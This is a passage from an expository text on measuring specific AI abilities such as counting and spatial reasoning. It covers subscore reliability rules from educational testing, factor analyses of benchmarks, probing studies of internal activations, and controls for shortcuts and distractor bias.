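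The training run can affect scores even more than the choice of questions. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples varied. On the main benchmark, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

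According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the copies used grammar to some extent, while others relied mostly on which words the two sentences shared. Juneja and colleagues found almost the same two groups by studying the models' parameters. Each group's parameters lay in a separate region of good settings, with worse settings in between.

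Variation between runs isn't always this meaningful. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller version, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.80 points on the test set but only an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar questions, so most of the variation came from the choice of test questions. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between the trained copies.

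These results support separate tests, because 100 models with nearly the same total behaved very differently. But they also weaken conclusions about which design is better. Ribeiro and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa without repeating the training, so a separately trained copy of BERT might have handled "before" and "after" correctly. That matters a lot to a researcher comparing designs, but not to someone who plans to use the tested copy.

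Kuhnle plotted the lowest and highest scores of his three runs as well as the average. The runs rarely differed much, except on the simplest test, where the relation network didn't learn reliably. Because the runs mostly agreed, the large spatial differences are unlikely to be due to chance in training, though three runs are few compared with 100.

### Acting on the results

Finding the cause of a difference and changing that cause gives stronger evidence that the difference is real. Kuhnle and Copestake did this for spatial relations. Only FiLM and the relation network included the coordinates of each image region, so the other models had to infer each region's position.

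When Kuhnle and Copestake removed the coordinates from the relation network, its accuracy fell to about the level of the multimodal core. When they added coordinates to the multimodal core, it did as well as the relation network. The relation network's advantage therefore came from the coordinates. Its designers had made it process regions in pairs so that it could reason about relations, but this made no difference on these tests.

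FiLM did almost as well without coordinates, so it must have had another source of spatial information. It uses convolutional layers, which combine each region with its neighbours, and four of them are enough to connect regions across the whole image. Adding convolutional layers alone to the multimodal core didn't help, but adding both the layers and FiLM's way of bringing in the question raised the core's accuracy almost to FiLM's level.

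Even the baseline improved greatly when it received both features and brought in the question earlier, reaching about 70% on explicit relations, 93% on captions like "The left square is red" and 94% on those with "leftmost". A single total could have shown that FiLM was better, but would have given little indication of which part of it to copy. The improvement was measured on the same artificial tests that revealed the problem, so it is not yet known whether it extends to photographs.

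Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake also improved a model by changing its training. In their earlier experiments, FiLM with its original settings hardly learned relational statements, although the same design did very well on CLEVR. When they trained it first on scenes with only two objects and simple spatial relations, and then on the full relational test, its accuracy rose to about 95%.

Mixing the simple and difficult examples also brought the model to about 95% again, but only in the right proportions. It stayed at chance when the simple examples made up 45% or 60% of the data. Its low score on relations had reflected how it was learning, not a limit on what the design could learn. This is also a reason for caution about the main comparison, which used different settings and in which FiLM was the best model at spatial relations.

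There is less evidence that the larger systems were repaired. The Microsoft team told Ribeiro and colleagues that it planned to fix the bugs in the next version of its model and to use CheckList in future development, but their paper gives no results from a repaired version. Mai and colleagues recommend using ability profiles to choose a vision model for a particular job and to improve its weak points, but they leave the improvements to the developers.

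## When does a separate score add information to the total?

A separate counting score adds little if the models that count best are also the best at everything else, because the total scores then already show which models probably count well. It can even predict counting ability less accurately than the total does, because it comes from fewer questions and so depends more on luck. Educational testers face the same problem when students and schools ask for results by topic, and they have developed rules for deciding which subscores are worth reporting.

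### Haberman's rule

In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it gives a more accurate estimate of a person's true subscore than their total score does. The true subscore is the average subscore the person would get over many equivalent versions of the test.

The accuracy of the first estimate depends on the subscore's reliability. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people or models tested:

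$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance due to luck}}.$$

Suppose a group of models averages 80% on a counting test with 100 questions. The random choice of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the test's reliability is 64/(64 + 16), or 0.80. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the reliability of the same test falls to 16/(16 + 16), or 0.50. Lengthening the test to 10,000 questions would raise that to 0.99.

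Haberman measures the accuracy of each estimate by the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the estimate}}{\text{variance of the true subscores}}.$$

A PRMSE of 0 means that the estimate is no better than giving everyone the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. The PRMSE equals the square of the correlation between the estimate and the true subscore. When the estimate is based on the subscore itself, the PRMSE is the subscore's reliability. A subscore therefore passes if its reliability is higher than the PRMSE of the estimate based on the total.

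Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an example from a test for future primary school teachers, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An imaginary candidate, Mary, gets 12 points in mathematics and 75 in total. The averages are 19.4 and 78.6. Because the mathematics subscore has a reliability of 0.85, the first estimate moves 85% of the way from the average to her score:

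$$19.4 + 0.85 \times (12 - 19.4) = 13.1.$$

The second estimate uses only her total, with a multiplier of 0.31 that depends on how the two scores vary together:

$$19.4 + 0.31 \times (75 - 78.6) = 18.3.$$

Her total is nearly average, so it does not indicate that she is weak at mathematics. The table shows how accurate each kind of estimate is across all candidates.

| Subject | PRMSE of the subscore (its reliability) | PRMSE of the total | PRMSE of both combined |
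|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts and reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore measures its subject better than the total does; even for science knowledge, the total is a better guide than the science subscore. But the science subscore still adds some information, because an estimate that combines it with the total is better than either alone. Sinharay and colleagues suggest reporting such combinations, though they admit that it may be hard to explain to the public why a reading score depends partly on writing.

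### Feinberg and Wainer's approximation

A subscore is more likely to add information to the total if it measures something different from the rest of the test. Luck weakens the correlation between two scores even when the abilities behind them are identical, so the raw correlation can understate how similar those abilities are. Testers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, two scores that each have a reliability of 0.5 and correlate at 0.4 have a corrected correlation of 0.8.

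Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, use this to approximate Haberman's comparison:

$$\text{value-added ratio} = 1.15 + 0.51\,r_1 - 0.67\,r_2.$$

Here $r_1$ is the subscore's reliability and $r_2$ is its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. The ratio estimates the subscore's reliability divided by the total's PRMSE, so a subscore is worth reporting if the ratio is above 1.

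Take two subscores that both have a reliability of 0.90. If the first has a corrected correlation of 0.95 with the rest of the test, its ratio is

$$1.15 + 0.51 \times 0.90 - 0.67 \times 0.95 = 0.97,$$

so it isn't worth reporting. If the second has a corrected correlation of 0.70, its ratio is

$$1.15 + 0.51 \times 0.90 - 0.67 \times 0.70 = 1.14,$$

so it is. With a reliability of 0.90, the dividing line is a corrected correlation of about 0.91. With a reliability of only 0.60, the correlation has to be below 0.68.

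Feinberg and Wainer derived the equation from simulated exams for people, so it may not fit AI benchmarks as well. They checked it on 12 subscores from two real exams and report that it led to the same decision as Haberman's method every time. But the ratio can be far off. For one subscore on an exam for doctors in training, Haberman's method gives 2.0 and the equation gives 1.3.

When the ratio is close to 1, the decision can depend on rounding. One public health subscore has a reliability of 0.78 and a corrected correlation of 0.83. Its ratio is 1.05 by Haberman's method and 0.99 by the equation, and Feinberg and Wainer round these to 1.1 and 1.0. *Methods for Examining the Psychometric Quality of Subscores* (Wedman and Lyrén, 2015) describes a dispute over the equation's accuracy. Haberman and two colleagues called it often inaccurate, and Feinberg and Wainer replied that it is still useful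 if people don't demand too much precision. The equation is a reasonable first check, but anyone with the full results can calculate Haberman's figures directly.

### Subscores in tests for people

Few subscores pass. Sinharay found that 16 of 25 tests in use had no subscore worth reporting, although several of those 16 reported subscores anyway. In the other nine, only some subscores passed, even though the subscores on each test averaged at least 24 questions. In his simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 questions and a corrected correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to pass.

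Sinharay and colleagues show that subscores based on fewer questions can be unreliable. They split the mathematics and science questions of the teachers' test into three equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 384 candidates who did well in mathematics and badly in science on the first form, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on the second. Of the 373 with the opposite profile on the first form, only 49% scored higher in science on the second. A school that used the first form to choose extra lessons would have picked the wrong subject for many of these candidates.

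The low pass rate partly reflects how people build these tests. Many exams aim to measure one broad skill, and their publishers add subscores later because clients want more detail. Subscores pass more often when they cover broader and longer parts of a test. Haberman found that both section scores of the SAT, an American college admissions test, passed in 2002, but none of the smaller subtest scores did. Lyrén found that most subscores passed on another college admissions test.

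Whether a separate score passes can also depend on the method used to test it. Wedman and Lyrén applied seven methods to two versions of a college admissions test. The two section scores passed under every method, but depending on the method, either almost all the subtest scores passed or none did. They recommend Haberman's rule because it has the firmest theoretical basis.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

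Researchers who study AI benchmarks have mostly used factor analysis instead of Haberman's rule. They use it to look for a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A factor that accounts for most of the variation between models is called a general factor.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Zhu studied 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at two reasoning settings twice. Among the 96 configurations with complete results, the first of three factors explained 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that the benchmarks share. A standard statistical rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one.

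The same pattern appears within a single benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions in eight categories, including mathematics, chemistry and engineering. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 of its questions. If chemistry were a separate ability, the same models should tend to get the chemistry questions right. But the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of answers.

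To interpret that number, Sharma and colleagues needed to know what to expect from 29 models by chance, so they simulated 29 models that differed in only one ability. The labels explained 3.1% on average, and anything below 4.2% was consistent with a single ability. The team then simulated models with two or three separate abilities, each covering several subjects. The method detected these abilities in 79% of the simulations when they correlated at 0.8, but in only about a third when they correlated at 0.9. The models are therefore unlikely to have clearly distinct abilities for these groups of subjects, but the method could have missed small differences.

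Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't support claims about distinct capabilities, but another of their results makes that conclusion less certain than the 3.5% alone suggests. They ranked the models by accuracy in each subject and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.43, while the simulations with a single ability averaged 0.68 and very rarely gave a value as low as 0.43. Some subjects have few questions (engineering has 18), which makes their rankings noisy, but the simulated subjects were just as small.

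### What a dominant factor leaves out

Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's results. He held out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once from their average and once from three factors. For four benchmarks modelled on paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but with a linear method it was larger than expected by chance.

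The result depends on the prediction method. Three factors did better with both linear methods that Zhu tried, while a single factor or average did better with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. Zhu takes the linear results as a reason to publish benchmark scores separately. A simpler reason is that even the better prediction left almost a fifth of the variation unexplained. Part of that is noise, but the rest is information that only the held-out benchmark provides.

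Separate scores can pass Haberman's rule even when there is a large general factor. Kearns analysed 19 narrow tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, including counting objects, following directions and putting adjectives in the right order. The average correlation between two tasks' scores was 0.64. Suppose every pair had exactly this correlation and every task had a reliability of 0.90. One dimension would then account for 66% of the variation, but the total would have a PRMSE of only 0.72 for any single task. The task's own score would be a much better guide, with a PRMSE of 0.90.

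Under the same assumptions, a task's score passes if its reliability is above 0.80. A 250-question test on which models average half right reaches that level if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 6 points. For Zhu's benchmarks, which have an average correlation of 0.79, the reliability would have to be above 0.89. These figures are rough because real correlations vary from pair to pair. Most school subscores fail, and their reliability is often around 0.7, below both thresholds. That doesn't settle the matter for AI, because a program that writes counting questions can make the test long enough to reach the reliability it needs.

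In Kearns's data, the actual correlations ranged from 0.11, for a task about sports and a logic puzzle about who is lying, to 0.93, for two tasks that involve recalling details from a list. Of these two pairs, only the recall tasks have nearly interchangeable scores. The statistical rule that kept one factor in Zhu's data kept five in Kearns's.

### Model size and release date

Much of the general factor may come from comparing large models with small ones, or new models with old ones. A larger model usually does better at counting, following directions and almost everything else, so these scores rise together even if the abilities are separate. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu controlled for release date instead, because developers rarely publish the size of their newest models. The first factor's share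 fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models, the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points.

A buyer usually chooses between models of about the same age, and often about the same price, so separate scores are probably more useful to a buyer than the general factor suggests. But these models are also closer in ability, which makes every score less reliable, so the tests need more questions to tell them apart.

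The factor's share also depends on the scale used for the scores. Kearns found that one factor explained 72% of the common variance in the raw scores. He then converted them to a scale that allows for scores flattening out near the bottom and top of a test. On this scale, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, even before he took model size into account. A similar conversion had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 92%. A figure such as 75% is therefore partly a result of the method and doesn't measure how much of a model's ability is general.

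Hardy and colleagues compared six structures for the Open LLM Leaderboard results and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The separate factors were clearest for benchmarks with a well-defined task. For example, training a model to follow instructions had a strong and consistent effect on the factor for an instruction-following benchmark. None of the training methods they examined reliably affected the factor for BIG-Bench Hard, which they treated as a single benchmark. Kearns found several factors among BIG-Bench Hard's tasks, so averaging the task scores had probably cancelled out their differences.

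### Is the general factor getting weaker?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that language models are becoming more specialised. He grouped models into four periods by release date and, for each period, measured how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single component explained. The benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

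| Period | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the final drop to models that reason step by step before answering, which improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. That is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common, and by chance it usually explains much more. Replacing one model could change the result completely. Krakauer calls the conclusions provisional.

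Saturation could also cause the drop. When the best models all score above 90% on a benchmark, most of the remaining differences between them are noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. The general factor would then seem to weaken even if the models hadn't become more specialised.

In Zhu's much larger sample, collected in July 2026, the first component still explained 79% of the variance across twelve benchmarks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Zhu combined models from different periods, and progress over time strengthens the general factor. Testing Krakauer's claim would require repeating his analysis with dozens of models per period, on benchmarks those models haven't saturated.

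### Evidence on sub-skills

Most of these studies divide abilities by subject or by type of work, not by sub-skill. Chemistry and engineering questions may both require reading, recall and arithmetic. If two models differ only in arithmetic, the difference will affect both subjects and look like part of a general factor. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis couldn't detect abilities that cut across subjects, so it provides little evidence about whether counting is separate from judging spatial relations. Kearns's tasks come closest to sub-skills, but several still require more than one.

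*Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities* (2025) tested models on five narrower abilities, all spatial, and found correlations below 0.4 between every pair. The paper treats this as evidence that the abilities are independent. But the correlations aren't corrected for measurement error, and if the tests are unreliable, a raw correlation of 0.4 could be 0.8 after correction. Three models also failed completely on spatial orientation, and a few extreme scores can change a correlation a great deal.

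Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests, one of which consists of visual pattern-completion puzzles. Scores on these puzzles had almost no correlation with the models' average on general benchmarks (0.09). They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both. If these correlations hold for more models, the puzzles add information that the average lacks.

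*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) compares nine models on five abilities after removing each model's overall strength. Removing it produces negative correlations by itself, because a model that does better than expected on one ability must do worse than expected on some of the others for the differences to cancel out. If the five abilities vary equally, the correlations average −0.25 for this reason alone. The paper reports a correlation of −0.76 between knowledge and perception and suggests a trade-off between the two, but with only nine models, chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

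*Spatial-IQ* checks, within each model, whether a right answer to one task goes with a right answer to another task about the same scene. Mental rotation had little correlation with most of the counting tasks, usually between −0.05 and 0.20. But a single answer is a very noisy measure. Even two versions of the rotation task, with turns of 90° and 180°, correlated at only about 0.2 in most of the leading models. The weak correlations are therefore only slight evidence that rotation and counting are separate abilities.

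*HumanSightBench* (2026) found that different recent image-processing models led on different perceptual abilities. Qwen-3.8-Max was the sole leader on five abilities and Seed-Evolving on two, and no model led on most of them. This fits the idea that the abilities are separate, although small differences in score can also change which model comes first.

Together, these results suggest that perceptual sub-skills overlap less than school subjects do, but the evidence is weak. A convincing study would give hundreds of models a suite of unit tests, each with enough questions to make its score reliable. Kuhnle's ShapeWorld experiments had enough questions but covered only five model designs.

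### Ranking models and meeting a standard

Haberman's rule and factor analysis both concern differences between test takers. They help identify which model is best at counting, but a user may instead need to know whether a particular model counts well enough. Educational testers call the first comparison norm-referenced and the second criterion-referenced.

Suppose four models have total scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on counting. The two scores are perfectly correlated, so the counting test adds nothing to the ranking. But the test also shows that even the best model miscounts half the time, so a shop that needs 99% accuracy to count its stock can't use any of them. The shop could work out each counting score by subtracting 40 points from the total, but only because someone had already run the counting test and found that gap.

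A strong but imperfect correlation leaves too much uncertainty for this purpose. Suppose that counting has a correlation of 0.95 with the rest of the test, as in the case that failed Feinberg and Wainer's equation, and that the models' counting accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions of counting from the other scores will then typically be off by about 3 points:

$$10 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 3.1.$$

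If a model's predicted accuracy is 97%, its real accuracy could easily be 92% or 99%, so the shop would have to test counting directly.

Reliability can also be misleading when every model gets almost the same score on a test. There are then no real differences to measure, so the reliability is close to zero and the test fails Haberman's rule. The test may still reveal something important, such as the weakness with joined statements that all four newer designs shared in Kuhnle's experiments.

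The same applies to questions that every model gets wrong. Sharma and colleagues removed 85 such questions from their analysis of Humanity's Last Exam because those questions can't distinguish one model from another. *HumanSightBench* reports such questions as a finding. Before an update that added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models failed 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs. Both choices make sense, because the first study was about differences between models and the second was also about what current models can't do.

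Haznitrama and colleagues found a case where the two kinds of comparison can give very different pictures. Their ten models' average scores on three cognitive tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on general benchmarks, so the general benchmarks were a good guide to the overall ranking. In one of the tests, the model searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes it knows are empty. On the hard version with images, several models scored close to zero, although they could see a record of all their earlier moves. People scored 0.88 out of 1 without such a record.

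A model can also rank first and still be far below the standard that matters. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which tests simple visual perception, compared eight models with people. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 68.7%, while the people scored 95.4%.

To check one model against a standard, a tester needs to know how precise that model's score is, but doesn't need other models' results. If a model answers 99 of 100 counting questions correctly, the margin of error is about 2 points, so its real accuracy could be 97%. With 10,000 questions and the same score, the margin is about 0.2 points.

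## Can a test isolate one ability?

A precise score on a counting test is only useful if the test measures counting. Kuhnle and Copestake called their proposed datasets "atomic", which suggests that each one tests an ability with no smaller parts. But Kuhnle concedes in his thesis that there are often no obvious atomic units, since a tester can always narrow or widen a test of counting.

### Does the method need true atoms?

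*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) splits counting into parts that psychologists distinguish in children. The researchers gave nine multimodal models a tool for placing numbered tags on a picture, much as a child points at each object while counting aloud. They knew where every object was, so they could tell whether a model had missed an object, tagged one twice or tagged an empty spot. They also checked whether the model's answer matched the number of tags it had placed.

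Two of the models seemed equally good at counting black dots without the tool, but they differed a lot when they used it:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at least 80% accurate up to | 7 dots | 7 dots |
| Typical distance from tag to object (share of image's shorter side) | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Objects without a tag, per 100 | 27.6 | 79.4 |
| Tags on empty spots, per 100 objects | 21.2 | 31.9 |
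| Answer matches number of tags | 88.5% | 64.7% |

GPT-5 mini placed its tags badly and then often didn't use them. These two failures can be split further. For example, a badly placed tag could mean that the model didn't find the object, or that it found the object but got the coordinates wrong.

Whether it matters that a test isolates one ability depends on what the tester wants from the result. The clear pass or fail that Kuhnle wants requires testing something close to a single, indivisible ability, because a model that has only some of the abilities in a test will score somewhere in between.

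A test only has to be narrower than the task to help trace a fault. If a model fails on "How many cubes are to the left of the red sphere?" but passes a plain counting test with similar pictures, the tester can look at spatial relations next, even if counting itself involves several abilities. Programmers work the same way. A test that adds 2 and 3 can help them find a bug even though it doesn't check each operation inside the processor.

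This looser standard is better and fits Kuhnle's habit of following each result with a narrower test. Adopting it means giving up the word "atomic" and no longer expecting every test to end in a clear pass or fail. Tests still need to isolate abilities, because a model's result on a counting test may not reflect whether it can count.

### Failing for another reason

To answer a counting question, a model also has to read the question, recognise the objects and give the answer in the required form. A mistake in any of these can look like a failure to count.

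Testers can make recognition easier with plain shapes, or with boxes around the objects as in AVA-Bench. They can ask the same question in several ways to check whether the wording is the problem. They also need to vary the form of the answer. Jia and colleagues first asked for a single number and then, for the same 50 pictures of dots, let the models reason in writing before answering. This raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 58% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%, reversing the order of the two models.

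Researchers can also look for the right answer inside the model. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) did this with four multimodal models and pictures of one to nine objects. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer. They trained probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from the activations. Most kinds of probe recovered the true number of objects well, often from earlier layers than those that best predicted the model's answer. Other probes predicted whether the answer would be wrong. When the researchers used these predictions to decide when to ask a model again, its accuracy rose by up to 15.6 points.

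In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in seven models. Probes could read the number of objects from the image component of both strong and weak models. The weak models lost much of this information in the language component before they answered.

These probes don't prove that a model has counted, because they were trained on the correct answers and might compute part of the answer themselves. El-Shangiti and colleagues therefore pushed the model's activations directly towards the pattern that a probe associated with the right number. The models' accuracy rose, while pushes in random directions lowered it. But the researchers needed to know the right number to choose the direction, so the experiment is good evidence that these activations influence the answer and weaker evidence that the model had already found the right one.

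These results give developers a reason to look for the fault in the language component, but users still get a wrong count.

### Spatial words as distractors

*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) examines a failure that depends on the answer options. Ma, Liu and colleagues showed nine open models simple computer-generated scenes with two objects and asked where one was relative to the other. In one example, a model correctly chose between "left" and "right". When they added "behind" as a third option, the model chose it every time, although the picture was the same.

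Models sometimes pick an option because of its letter or place in the list. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues presented the options in every possible order and counted a picture as correct only if the model was right each time. A model therefore needed 2 right answers per picture with two options, 6 with three and 24 with four.

They then selected 55 extreme cases, from seven of the nine models, for closer study. Each case combined a model, a set of pictures, a correct relation, a wrong option and an added spatial word. In every case, the model answered all the questions correctly with two options, and its accuracy fell by at least 80 percentage points when the spatial word was added as a third.

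Some of this drop could have come from the longer list or the stricter scoring. So the researchers replaced the added word with "quartz", "violin" or "lantern", which kept the list the same length. The average drop was 16.7 points with these words and 97.8 points with the spatial words. In 97.7% of the errors with a spatial word, the answer chosen was that word.

They also went back to two options but used the distracting word as the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 100% on the original pairs to 16.3%. A test of "left" versus "right" therefore checks one contrast, and a model can get a perfect score on it but still be unable to choose correctly between "left" and "behind".

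Ma and colleagues argue that the models had not lost the visual information. A probe could read the true relation from the activations 99.8% of the time, even when the model answered wrongly. With a blank picture, the probe's accuracy fell to 13.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also copied a model's internal state from a two-option question into the matching three-option question. From about 60% of the way through the network, this restored the right answer.

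The repair is further evidence, because the researchers left the image component unchanged. They trained only the language component, using preferred and rejected answers about a single pair of objects, a ring and a pyramid.

| | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 selected cases, before | 100% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 55 selected cases, after | 99.9% | 91.7% | 81.6% |
| Nine models on six datasets, before | 64.9% | 41.8% | 27.8% |
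| Nine models on six datasets, after | 84.9% | 74.4% | 62.1% |

One pair of objects can't have taught the models much about seeing, so the improvement on other pictures suggests that many of the errors arose when the models chose their answers. Changing the instructions alone didn't help much, and three-option accuracy never rose above 10.7%.

All nine models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues caution that their explanation may not apply to questions without answer options, and they didn't test counting. Even so, the study gives test designers a reason to vary the wrong answers as well as their order.

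### Passing by a shortcut

A model that lacks an ability can still pass a test of it if the test contains cues to the answers. The usual control is a single-modality baseline, such as Kuhnle's image-only and caption-only models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, passes this check, since GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images or videos and 6.6% without them. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a test that fails it for one type of question, about parts and wholes. Three recent models answered 64–90% of these questions correctly without seeing the image. The Polish benchmark in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) adds the opposite control, which removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options.

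These "blind" tests detect only the cues that a model can already use. In VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. A model can take advantage of this only if it has been trained on similar questions.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a stronger check. They split a benchmark into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. On VSI-Bench, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100. On MMStar, whose designers had removed questions that models could answer without the images, the score rose by only about five points.

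Brown and colleagues also trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent progress in spatial reasoning didn't depend on the videos. They then removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. The trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, still well above the 20.3 it had scored on the remaining questions before training. Kuhnle's baselines already met the stronger standard of being trained on the same kind of data as the full models.

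Neither check detects a shortcut in which the model uses the image but not the ability being tested. For example, a model can recognise a rabbit and answer that it has two ears without counting them. Minimal pairs, two test items that differ only in the detail that matters, can expose this. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) paired ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Most of the models' wrong answers were the usual number, which suggests that they answered from memory. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five earlier models averaged 2.1% when counting the legs of animals with one extra leg.

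A perfect minimal pair isn't always possible. If $N$ objects each cover an area $a$, their total area is

$$A = N \times a.$$

Changing the number of objects in a picture must also change either their size or the total area they cover. Fu and colleagues therefore used two sets of pictures. In the first, every object had the same size, so the total area grew with the number. In the second, the total area stayed the same, so the objects shrank as their number grew. A model that judged number by total area would do badly on the second set, but the weaker models' accuracy rose from 20% on the first set to 32% on the second. This rules out total area as their main cue. It doesn't show that they could count better, because the objects in the second set were also larger at every number below 100, and probably easier to see.

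### Pairing, estimating or counting "most"

Even a test without shortcuts doesn't reveal how a model finds its answers. In *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2018) tried to find out how FiLM judges captions such as "More than half the shapes are red". A model could pair red shapes with the others and see which kind is left over, estimate both numbers, or count exactly. Pairing should get harder when the red shapes are far from the others, and estimating should get harder when the two numbers are close, but neither should affect exact counting.

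The study follows an experiment by Paul Pietroski and colleagues, who showed people pictures of coloured dots for a fifth of a second. People estimated the number of dots, even in arrangements where pairing the dots would have worked better. Human estimates roughly fit Weber's law, under which the difficulty of comparing two quantities depends on their ratio, so telling 7 from 8 is about as hard as telling 14 from 16.

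Kuhnle and Copestake trained two copies of FiLM on ordinary ShapeWorld pictures with up to 15 objects. The first copy's captions used many numbers and fractions, and only about 8% of the captions concerned halves. The second copy's captions used only "more than half" and "less than half". On ordinary test pictures, the first copy scored 98.9% and the second 99.4%, so either would have passed most tests of the ability to judge "more than half" and "less than half".

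The researchers then tested both copies on pictures of just two kinds of object, in three layouts. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the seven ratios.

| Training captions | Layout | 1:2 | 4:5 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many numbers and fractions | Random | 100 | 94 | 85 |
| | Mixed pairs | 99 | 93 | 82 |
| | Opposite sides | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Only halves | Random | 100 | 93 | 87 |
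| | Mixed pairs | 100 | 90 | 79 |
| | Opposite sides | 100 | 86 | 80 |

Accuracy fell in every layout as the numbers got closer, as we would expect if the models were estimating. If they had used pairing, they should have done best on mixed pairs, but they did at least as well on random layouts. They didn't rely mainly on area either, because accuracy at any ratio fell by at most five points when Kuhnle and Copestake adjusted the sizes so that both kinds covered the same area.

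Kuhnle and Copestake also tested the first copy on ratios as close as 10:11 to find its Weber fraction, the ratio at which accuracy is 75%. It was about 1.11 for random layouts and mixed pairs and 1.16 for opposite sides. The usual figure for people is 1.14, or 8/7. They conclude that the model had learned something like the human system for estimating numbers, with layout and area as minor influences.

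The case against exact counting is strong, but a model that counts and sometimes misses an object could produce a similar decline. From 4:5 to 7:8, the groups always differ by one object, while the total rises from 9 to 15. More objects mean more chances to miss one, and a single miss can change the answer. Comparing 7:8 with 14:16 would help separate the two explanations. A model that estimates should find both equally hard, while a model that counts with occasional slips should do better on 14:16, where the groups differ by two.

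Kuhnle and Copestake also argue against counting because FiLM goes through a fixed sequence of steps, whereas exact counting repeats a step for each object. This rules out counting without limit, but a network could still detect up to 15 objects at once and add them up. They also acknowledge that behaviour alone probably can't rule out pairing.

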